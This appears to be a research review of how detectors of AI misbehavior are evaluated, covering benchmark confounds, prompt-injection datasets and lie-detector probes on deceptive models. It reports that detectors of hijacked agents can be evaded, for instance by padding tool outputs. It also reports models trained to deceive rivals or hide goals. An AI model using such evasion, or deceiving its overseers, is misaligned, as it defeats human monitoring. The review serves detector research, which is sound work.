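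On Population, Llama learned to treat the names differently, but its detectors still scored at chance. EleutherAI describes Llama as less quirky than Mistral on the sets where detection was hard, but "still unambiguously quirky." Llama's mean scores on Hemisphere, NLI and Sentiment were almost as low without a comparable flip, so the flip is not needed to explain the failure on Population.

Quirkiness is an imperfect predictor of detection performance. Detection was poor on Sentiment despite its high quirkiness, and excellent on modular addition with Mistral, where quirkiness was low.

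### How far apart Alice and Bob are in the activations

EleutherAI found a better predictor in the activations themselves. For each layer, it calculated the *class separation*

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the mean activations for the two kinds of test prompt, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations. If $S$ is close to zero, the two groups have nearly the same mean compared with how much individual examples vary. Calculating it requires knowing which examples are anomalous, so $S$ can help explain a result but cannot serve as a detector.

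Llama had lower separation than Mistral, which may explain its poor results on the non-arithmetic sets. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. They name SciQ as a notable exception, with poor detection despite high separation, and suggest that the label shift may have contributed.

This is some of the best evidence for the label-shift explanation. Alice's and Bob's examples had different activations, but the detector did not rank them correctly. The reason may be that $S$ measures how far apart the two groups are, whereas the detector measures how far each is from the trusted data. If Bob often answers "true" where Alice answers "false," the groups would move apart, raising $S$, but Bob's examples would move closer to the trusted data, lowering the AUROC.

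Population is the opposite kind of exception. EleutherAI found that some layers of Mistral had relatively high AUROCs on this set despite low separation. A small difference between the means can be enough for a high AUROC if the trusted data vary little in the direction of that difference.

Mistral on SciQ is therefore the result that label shift explains best. The paper includes it in neither of its lists of failures, and the reversal appears where label shift predicts it. But label shift doesn't fully explain the result, because detection was also close to chance where Alice and Bob agree.

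### The missing comparison

To measure how much of the failure comes from the flip, someone would have to run the same detector on the same model and question set, changing only the mix of answers. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor EleutherAI reports this comparison. Comparing SciQ with Population cannot isolate the flip's effect, because the two sets also differ in subject, faulty rule and how strongly the rule affects the activations.

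EleutherAI had the data for a partial check. It set aside easy examples for Alice and Bob, with names from the first four in each group, but its result tables cover the hard test examples. The easy examples would match the trusted data in difficulty and in their mix of correct answers. If detectors still scored about 0.5 on these examples in SciQ, neither the flip nor the difficulty shift could be the main cause. If they scored much higher, that would suggest one or both mattered, but the check could not show which. The normal names would also no longer be new, so a detector might score well just by noticing unfamiliar names.

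Lyons Keenan and colleagues removed the difficulty shift from their own test on quirky models by using trusted and test questions of the same difficulty. But they used only arithmetic questions, on which detectors already did well despite the shift, so their test provides little evidence about SciQ.

The full comparison on SciQ would require enough easy "false" questions and hard "true" questions to balance both groups. No selection of existing Population questions would work, because the 30,000 cutoff ties each answer to a range of difficulties. The questions would have to change.

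## Confounds: when harmful and harmless test examples differ in something else

In the original quirky benchmark, the name in each prompt revealed whether the example was anomalous, which is a different flaw from the flipped answers in SciQ and Population. The name was a *confound*, a nuisance variable whose distribution differs between a benchmark's normal and anomalous examples.

A shift is a difference between the trusted data and the normal test data. It usually worsens the detector's results by causing false alarms or weakening the ranking. A confound is a difference between the normal and anomalous test examples, and it usually makes the detector look better than it is because the anomalous examples stand out for a reason unrelated to misbehavior.

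### Either can occur without the other

Suppose a detector responds only to difficulty, which makes it useless for catching misbehavior. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on easy questions and 2 on hard ones, whether or not the model misbehaves. The trusted questions are all easy, so a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false alarm rate on them. The test result depends entirely on which questions the benchmark's builder picks.

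| | No confound | Confound |
|---|---|---|
| **No shift** (normal test questions are easy) | Anomalous ones also easy: false-alarm rate 5%, AUROC 0.50 | Anomalous ones hard: false-alarm rate 5%, AUROC 0.92 |
| **Shift** (normal test questions are hard) | Anomalous ones also hard: false-alarm rate 64%, AUROC 0.50 | Anomalous ones easy: false-alarm rate 64%, AUROC 0.08 |

With a confound and no shift, the useless detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detection rate of 64% and an AUROC of 0.92. The detector in the earlier example of difficulty shift had the same three figures when hard questions did not raise its scores. That detector was responding to misbehavior, but we could not distinguish it from the useless one using this test.

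When there is both a shift and a confound, the ranking reverses, so a confound can also hurt. The SciQ questions on which Alice and Bob disagree have both, but in the model's answer rather than in difficulty.

Reducing a confound can introduce a shift, as happened when Johnston and colleagues gave the test prompts new names.

Finding a confound requires knowing which test examples are anomalous. A developer monitoring a deployed model doesn't know this, but a published benchmark comes with labels, so anyone can check it for confounds.

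### What a crude rule can predict

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, audited data sets for testing *guards*, models that approve or block the actions an AI agent wants to take with tools such as email or payment services. They distinguish three levels of evidence about a suspicious cue:

1. The cue predicts the label. A deliberately crude rule that uses only the cue does well on the benchmark.
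2. The guard's decisions correlate with the cue.
3. Editing the cue, and nothing else that matters, changes the guard's decision.

Evidence at one level is a reason to test the next, but does not establish it.

Their first data set, AgentDojo-Traj, contains 1,220 tool calls from four domains, of which 352 are unsafe. Some of the text the agents read contains planted instructions. The crude rule labels a call unsafe if most training calls to the same tool were unsafe, and gives calls to unfamiliar tools the most common label. Its F1 score was 0.901 when the training data covered all the domains, but 0.495 on domains left out of the training data. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.)

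This is partly because only 17% of the calls in the left-out domains used a tool name that also occurred in another domain. But the rule also failed on that 17%, where its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe calls and on unsafe calls, was 0.508, about chance. A tool that appeared mostly in unsafe calls in one domain could appear in many safe calls in another.

The second data set, AgentHarm-Traj, contains 731 calls, 525 of them unsafe. A rule that labels every call unsafe has an F1 score of 0.836 on it without using any cue. The same rule would score 0.45 on AgentDojo-Traj, where unsafe calls are less common. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 on both data sets.

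Unsafe calls are common in AgentHarm-Traj partly because the harmful interactions average 7.3 calls and the harmless ones 1.6. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction equal weight, the F1 score of TS-Guard, a purpose-built guard, fell from 0.902 to 0.719. The F1 score of a rule that blocks every call would fall further, from 0.836 to 0.54, so TS-Guard's lead over that rule grows. TS-Guard's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.754 to 0.776.

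Crude rules also work on records of whole agent runs. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in these records. It had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, and 0.996 on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the source of AgentDojo-Traj. In AgentDrift, each category of run has its own template. The string "2026" occurs in 74% of the harmless training runs but 5% of the hijacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the AUROC, because many other words also differ. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998.

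Image benchmarks have similar problems. Several pair a photograph with a request and label the combination safe or unsafe. For example, asking how to serve a dish is safe if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if it shows spoiled food. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, fitted a linear classifier to coarse color statistics of the images in five such benchmarks, without using the requests.

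| Benchmark | AUROC from pixel statistics alone |
|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | 1.000 |
| VLGuard | 0.989 |
| MOSSBench (one subset) | 0.895 |
| VSCBench | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 0.586 |

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found that a rule calling every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe correctly labels 82.3% of MSSBench's conversational examples. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%. The rule works because the safe photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones came from the web. The color statistics did not reveal this difference in size, so MSSBench looks almost clean in this table. An audit can find only the cues that somebody thought to check, so a clean result is weak evidence that a benchmark has no confounds.

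Removing one cue can also reveal another. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, so the photograph alone could not predict the label. A linear probe on a model's activations had an AUROC of 0.94 when the model received the request with the real photograph and 0.96 with a blank gray image, so the wording of the request was enough to predict the label. Wording is a problem in text benchmarks too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six surface features of the answers in TruthfulQA, mainly negation, can separate correct from incorrect answers with 69% accuracy.

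Most of these crude rules are learned from labeled examples, which an anomaly detector does not have. It cannot learn that large photographs tend to be unsafe, but if the trusted data contain only small photographs, large ones will still differ from the trusted data. Similarly, AgentDojo's attack phrases would be new to any detector fitted to the harmless runs. A confound can therefore inflate an anomaly detector's measured performance even without labels.

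### Whether the detector uses the cue

When something other than harmfulness predicts the label, a detector can use it as a shortcut but doesn't necessarily do so. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether detectors do this with the pair of "INFORMATION" tags that AgentDojo's attacks place around the planted text. Every unsafe call in AgentDojo-Traj has the tags in its history, as do 321 of the 868 safe ones.

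All seven guards they screened blocked safe calls more often when the tags were present. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of safe calls with tags and 0.4% of those without, while GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 11% and 0.7%. This is evidence at the second level. The label is constant because the comparison includes only safe calls, but calls with tags also differ from those without in their requests, histories and arguments. The guards may have been reacting to any of these.

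For the third level, they chose 64 calls with tags, half of them safe and half unsafe, and edited each one in several ways. One edit changed the tags to read "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT," and another replaced the tool names with meaningless codes but kept the tools' descriptions. A placebo edit changed only the spacing. They ran each version three times. Haiku blocked every unsafe call in every version, so its reported accuracy implies these false-alarm rates on the safe calls:

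| Version | Haiku's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Spacing changed (placebo) | 50% |
| Tags reworded | 36% |
| Tool names replaced | 76% |
| Tags reworded and tool names replaced | 48% |

The false-alarm rate ranged from 36% to 76% although the proposed actions stayed the same. However, other guards did not show this effect. Luna's overall blocking rate changed by 0 points with reworded tags and by 1 point with new tool names. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on three of the 64 calls when the tags changed. Luna's 10-point gap at the second level therefore poorly predicted how it would respond to this edit.

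Even Haiku's result has two interpretations. The new tags mark the text more clearly as coming from an outside source, and a guard might reasonably be more cautious about a tool with a meaningless name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have independent reviewers check that the edits preserved everything relevant to safety. The sample is also small, and the whole effect of the reworded tags comes from six calls.

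Barrios and Barrios found that models apparently did not use image size, although it predicts the label in MSSBench. When they padded every photograph to the same size, the AUROCs of the two open models that had ranked the examples best fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. They also tested the seven commercial models on 88 pairs of images matched in size, where the size rule drops from 82.3% to 50%. The models' accuracies were within 6 points of those on the full set, and most were higher. These models had received only an instruction to judge safety, so they had no labeled examples to teach them that size predicted the label.

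Detectors trained on labeled data can depend heavily on such cues. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to reject planted instructions. In the training data, attacks often come late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted refusals of each. Without a defense, Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. With a defense called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first 6%. Inserting a word common in attacks, such as "sudo," into a harmless prompt raised refusals by up to 50%, while comparable technical words had no such effect.

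*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on probes trained to recognize harmful prompts from a model's activations. These probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the phrasing, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the sources, the probes flagged at most 17%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes on the original test, which could have been an early warning.

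In AgentDrift, hijacked runs tend to contain shorter tool outputs than harmless ones, and an attacker can control that length. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the output that carries the attack, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, and another's from 68% to zero. In AgentDojo, hijacked runs have a slight tendency towards longer outputs, so these detectors had learned something about how AgentDrift was made. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent.

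### Leaving out a whole data set

Editing works only for cues someone has already identified. Testing on data from a new source can reveal dependence on unknown cues, because many of them will be absent or no longer predict the label.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers of malicious prompts. The collection has 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets, which became 17 when Fomin merged two for testing. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these eleven sets also reveals the label of every prompt in it. A classifier that used a model's internal features identified the correct data set 96.6% of the time.

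The usual test splits each data set between training and testing. A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B then had an AUROC of 0.996. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, one trains the probe on all the data sets but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each data set. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. It also varied greatly between data sets, as these accuracies for Llama show:

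| Test data | Source included in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Jayavibhav (50% malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron emails (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The false-alarm rate on the Enron emails rose from about 1% to 17%. The failures also depended on the model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the probe on Llama still detected 99% of them, while a probe on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, detected none.

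The drop does not measure only the share of the original score that came from confounds. Leaving out a data set removes cues that identified it, but also introduces a shift, because the test prompts now come from an unfamiliar source. Even a probe that had learned only genuine signs of malice might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of attack, or raise false alarms on the first business emails it sees.

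Fomin's follow-up tests don't show how much each contributes. Accuracy still dropped by 12.5 points on five data sets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so the single-label sets cannot be the only cause. Removing 14 internal features whose usefulness depended on particular data sets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data sets lowered accuracy on left-out data by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a data set seem to overlap with those that indicate malice, so one cannot simply delete the confound.

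Leaving out a data set can also be too lenient a test. If the same method produced several of the malicious sets, a cue they share will remain in the others when any one of them is left out.

Abbasi and colleagues went further and tested detectors across benchmarks. Their word-based classifier was nearly perfect within AgentDrift and within AgentDojo, but its AUROC was 0.520 when they trained it on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo. None of the five kinds of detector they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, so the task was learnable.

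One existing monitor, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It needed no training on either benchmark and reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, although most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare. It does not read the tool outputs, so neither their length nor the planted attack text could help it directly. Its transfer suggests that training on a single benchmark caused the failure, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and definition of a hijacked run, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had evaluated it on AgentDojo before, so its result there may be somewhat optimistic.

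### When the cue is legitimate evidence

Some cues are legitimate for a detector to use. AgentDojo's tags show that text came from an outside source, which is a good reason to check the next action carefully. Similarly, a tool that sends money is riskier than one that reads a calendar. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they are not calling these benchmarks broken.

On VSCBench and MSSBench, Zhang and colleagues found that probes given only the image ranked new photographs with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90. They call this a shortcut because the benchmarks are supposed to test the combination of image and request. But some of these probes may be recognizing dangerous scenes, which a safety monitor should do. Relying on image size would be a clearer shortcut, because a photograph's size has no bearing on whether it shows something dangerous.

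A confounded benchmark also does not show that the model lacks the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues built a test from groups of four examples, in which a safe scene and a hazardous scene were each paired with a request to describe the scene and a request to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene was unsafe, so a rule based on the image or the request alone could rank the unsafe example first in at most half the groups. A probe with access to both ranked it first in 96% of the groups.

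A cue is useful to a detector if its relation to misbehavior also holds where developers use the detector. The tool names in AgentDojo-Traj don't meet this condition, because their relation to the label changed from one domain to the next. AgentDojo's attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs, but also in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed. They are excellent evidence of an attack, which a security team would want to know about. But an agent that ignores an attack has behaved as intended, so its run is normal under the definitions used here. The near-perfect AUROC was possible only because the harmless half of the test contained no failed attacks.

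Difficulty can also be legitimate but limited evidence of misbehavior. If a model misbehaves mostly on hard questions, a detector of hard questions will identify misbehavior better than chance, both in the benchmark and in deployment. It would help a developer choose which questions to send to reviewers, but it could not tell honest answers from misbehavior among the hard questions.

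## When two properties coincide in the calibration data

Anyone with a benchmark's labels can look for confounds among its test examples, but confounds in the data used to fit and calibrate the detector are harder to find. When a model behaves well, its answers are usually true, match what it would say by itself, are likely text, and follow the instructions. If these four properties always occur together in the calibration data, we cannot tell from those data which one the detector has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement *perfect aliasing*.

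### Four detectors with the same calibration results

Suppose that each of four detectors responds to one of these properties. A detector gives an answer a score of 0 if the answer has its property and 1 if it lacks it. On trusted data, all four give the same scores:

| Trusted example | Truth | Own answer | Likelihood | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says that Rome is in Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
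| The model says that 9 is not an even number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Held-out examples of the same kind would also score 0, so every detector would pass calibration with no false alarms. To tell the detectors apart, we need examples that have one property but not the other. In some of these, a researcher *prefills* the answer (writes it into the model's turn).

| New example | Truth | Own answer | Likelihood | Instruction |
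|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer "no" to everything, the model says that Rome is not in Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the same instruction, a researcher prefills the true answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Told to be honest, the model says that a failed backup succeeded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asked for one word, the model gives a correct full sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asked for an Italian city, the model would say "Rome," but a researcher prefills "Milan" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
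| The model happens to give a correct answer in very unusual words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the truth detector gives the opposite score to the other three detectors, so any of those three would rank this pair in the wrong order if a developer used it to detect truth. Two of the four detectors miss the lie about the backup, which is the kind of lie a developer would most want to catch.

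### A truth probe that follows the prescribed answer

Jayabahu studied this problem in a simple game. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, such as whether an access flag is set to 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. A linear probe learns to predict the secret bit from the activations just before the answer, using only ally trials.

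On ally trials, the true bit and the *prescribed answer*, the one the game calls for, are always the same. A probe trained to predict one therefore gets the same examples and labels as a probe trained to predict the other, so the two are a single probe. On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. Swapping the labels reverses every pairwise comparison that goes into the AUROC, so on those trials

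$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

One set of Gemma 2 9B models learned through reinforcement learning to deceive rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The truth was still readable, since a probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. The first probe's low score is therefore not evidence that the training had hidden or erased the truth. The second probe had correct labels for rival trials and about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties.

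A probe can still learn the right property when two properties coincide in the calibration data. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes on those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In the models where the probe reversed at the final layer, it often still ranked the truth perfectly at earlier layers, much as probes on quirky models did in the middle layers.

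Held-out calibration data also doesn't reveal which property a probe has learned. Jayabahu compared two probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B instructed to deceive rivals, using the same system prompt for both. One probe was fitted to ally trials with that prompt, and the other was fitted with a different prompt and reused unchanged. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reused one 0.986. Across 14 prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for newly fitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the reused probe. Someone who refitted the probe for each prompt could easily mistake changes in the probe for changes in the model, so Jayabahu recommends also reporting results from a probe that stays fixed across prompts.

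If the model answers with the digit itself, the character it is about to print also coincides with the other two properties on ally trials. A probe that reads the activations just before the answer might pick up only that character. Jayabahu therefore advises decorrelating the output symbol from the meaning of the answer. In the main experiments, each prompt sets a new code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. The prescribed answer then has almost no correlation with whether its letter comes first alphabetically (between −0.05 and −0.01). This check doesn't catch the two models that gave every rival the same answer, because they also used both letters about equally. To catch such cases, Jayabahu suggests reporting deception rates separately for each value of the true bit.

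These remedies have limits. Training on rival trials requires labeled examples of deception, which a developer may lack. The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. When a Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and perfect in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models that had to infer the bit reliably deceived rivals.

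### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Role-play can separate the same properties in more natural text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) put 1,486 yes-or-no questions to three language models. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They counted the character's answer as a lie because it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant.

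In the basic test, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. In the shared-prompt test, the researchers prefill both answers after the character's prompt. The true answer is then less likely than the false one and doesn't fit the assigned role. Three more tests each set truth against a single property:

- In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the false answer is more likely than the true one in every pair.
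- In the belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the answer may agree or disagree with her.
- In the compliance test, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]."

The table shows each detector's AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones, using Llama 3.3 70B. All the detectors are linear probes and differ mainly in their training data.

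| Training data | Basic | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
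| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair of replies to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| **The researchers' own mix** | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier detectors did well on the basic test, but two of those fell below chance when the true and false answers shared a prompt. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier detectors ranked the false answer as more honest. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, seems to have the wrong sign, since it scored 0.000 on the belief test. Flipping the sign would lower its compliance score to 0.044.

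The false answer in the compliance test probably also has the higher likelihood, because it has the right brackets. But likelihood can't explain all the failures, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored perfectly on the likelihood test and only 0.141 on the compliance test.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a detector on true and false statements plus questions whose instructions demand the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt requires "No" and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. They prefilled both answers and labeled "Yes" as honest, so truth no longer coincided with compliance or likelihood. The detector's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate these properties. Its 0.976 on the shared-prompt test is stronger evidence because the training data contained no characters like those in that test. Other properties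 probably still coincide. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 on the shared-prompt test.

Whether a detector should follow the assistant's beliefs depends on the developer. If a user asks for a flat-earther character, the developer may want false answers in that role, and flagging them would then be a false alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues flag them because a false claim can do the same harm whatever the model's reason for making it.

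Lies can also be recognizable by their wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a data set in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. One detector, built from activations recorded while the model played characters who hide or lack knowledge, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

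The researchers then kept only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main detectors built from role-play scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range of scores for random directions in the activations. A detector built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer scored 0.79, just above that range. It also worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Even this test does not completely isolate knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions.

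### Prompted and unprompted lies

Many lie detectors learn from models that researchers have told to lie. Being told to lie then coincides with lying, and Jayabahu gives a formula for how closely. If a model lies at rate $d_h$ after an honest instruction and $d_d$ after a deceptive one, and the two instructions are equally common, the instruction correctly labels a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h)+d_d\right]$$

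of the responses. If the model always obeys, the share is 1 and the two properties are perfectly aliased. If it lies 5% of the time after an honest instruction and 80% after a deceptive one, the share is 0.875.

A test by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, shows how a pooled score can hide the difference. The prompts contain sensitive facts, such as a security breach, and the user asks about them. Most of the lies came from models with an added instruction to deceive, but some came without one. A linear probe on the middle layer had the following results:

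| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all lies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Unprompted lies in the test set | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| Unprompted lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The pooled AUROC is an average over prompted and unprompted lies, weighted by how common each kind is. For the 70B model, 95.8% of the lies were prompted. A detector that was perfect on those and at chance on the rest would score 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98, so we can learn almost nothing about unprompted lies from the pooled figure.

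Unprompted lies might come from unusual scenarios, so the researchers also compared each lie with a truthful response to the same scenario. The probability that the lie scored higher was 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted lies but 0.53 to 0.72 for unprompted ones. The gap also appeared when they trained the detector on a fixed set of written responses instead of the models' own.

Hollinsworth and colleagues think the lies the detector missed are subtle ones that mislead through omission, euphemism or selective framing, so they do not take this result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. In one example, a logistics system has let through explosives disguised as religious artifacts. The supposedly deceptive response discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector gives both a score of 0.09. Some of the "missed lies" may therefore hardly be lies. But this reading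 also counts against the detector, because it implies that the good pooled score mostly reflects blatant lies.

Spontaneous lies are sometimes easier to detect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on these spontaneous lies. This was the best of several setups, and a language model had sorted and filtered the responses, which may have removed borderline cases. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones.

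Aliasing could explain the asymmetry. In the instructed data, the instruction determines the label, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction's effects, which it can't do in the spontaneous data. Luikham similarly suggests that the spontaneous data's noisier labels may have made the probe rely less on features of the setting.

### Do these detectors detect lying?

The title of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, expresses the most pessimistic view. They found that probes trained on true and false statements could fail on negated versions of the same statements. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reach a more limited conclusion. They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can help auditors find misbehavior, from a strong hope, that lie detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider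 the strong hope well out of reach.

Their evidence comes from 13 models they fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. The AUROCs fell less, to between 0.62 and 0.75, so the detectors retained some signal.

Such failures are hard to interpret if the model doesn't hold the belief it is supposedly lying about. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of the required beliefs in most earlier models of this kind. For their own models, they kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether some of the beliefs carried over to new tasks. For example, one model trained to believe that the user is female chose feminine forms when translating into French. These checks make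 a failure more informative, but selecting responses by their written reasoning also favors detectors that read that reasoning. The best of those detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

Others argue that lying is several problems, each needing its own calibration. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts used. Across ten data sets, the mean AUROC was 0.689 for a standard probe, 0.721 for the best single probe, and 0.797 for the best probe for each kind of deception.

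One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples looks like a case of aliasing. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who may downplay problems, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software issues before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. They suggest that the standard probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the data set that includes this example, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697.

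The 0.797 is weaker evidence for targeted probes than it looks, because the researchers picked the best probe for each data set after seeing the results. They also created 16 data sets with known types of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them and ranked among the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Matching therefore seems to help, but even 0.697 is a modest score.

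The best recent results come from broader training. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Many of the conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "no". The data contain all four combinations, so the word alone doesn't reveal whether the reply is a lie.

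These probes did much better on hidden goals, including on models that Cooney and colleagues had made. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models have different weights, so the probe might partly have detected which model gave the denial rather than whether it was honest. But the researchers also compared true and false denials within each of eight models. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie, had about the same median AUROC (0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

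The pessimists' evidence supports the claim that a detector with a high score on one kind of lie may fail on another, and that the score does not establish what the detector measures. Different training data fixed several of the failures, so the evidence does not show that activations lack the relevant information. The more optimistic results show that detectors can work well on lies like those in the tests, but not that a model has no false or hidden beliefs elsewhere.

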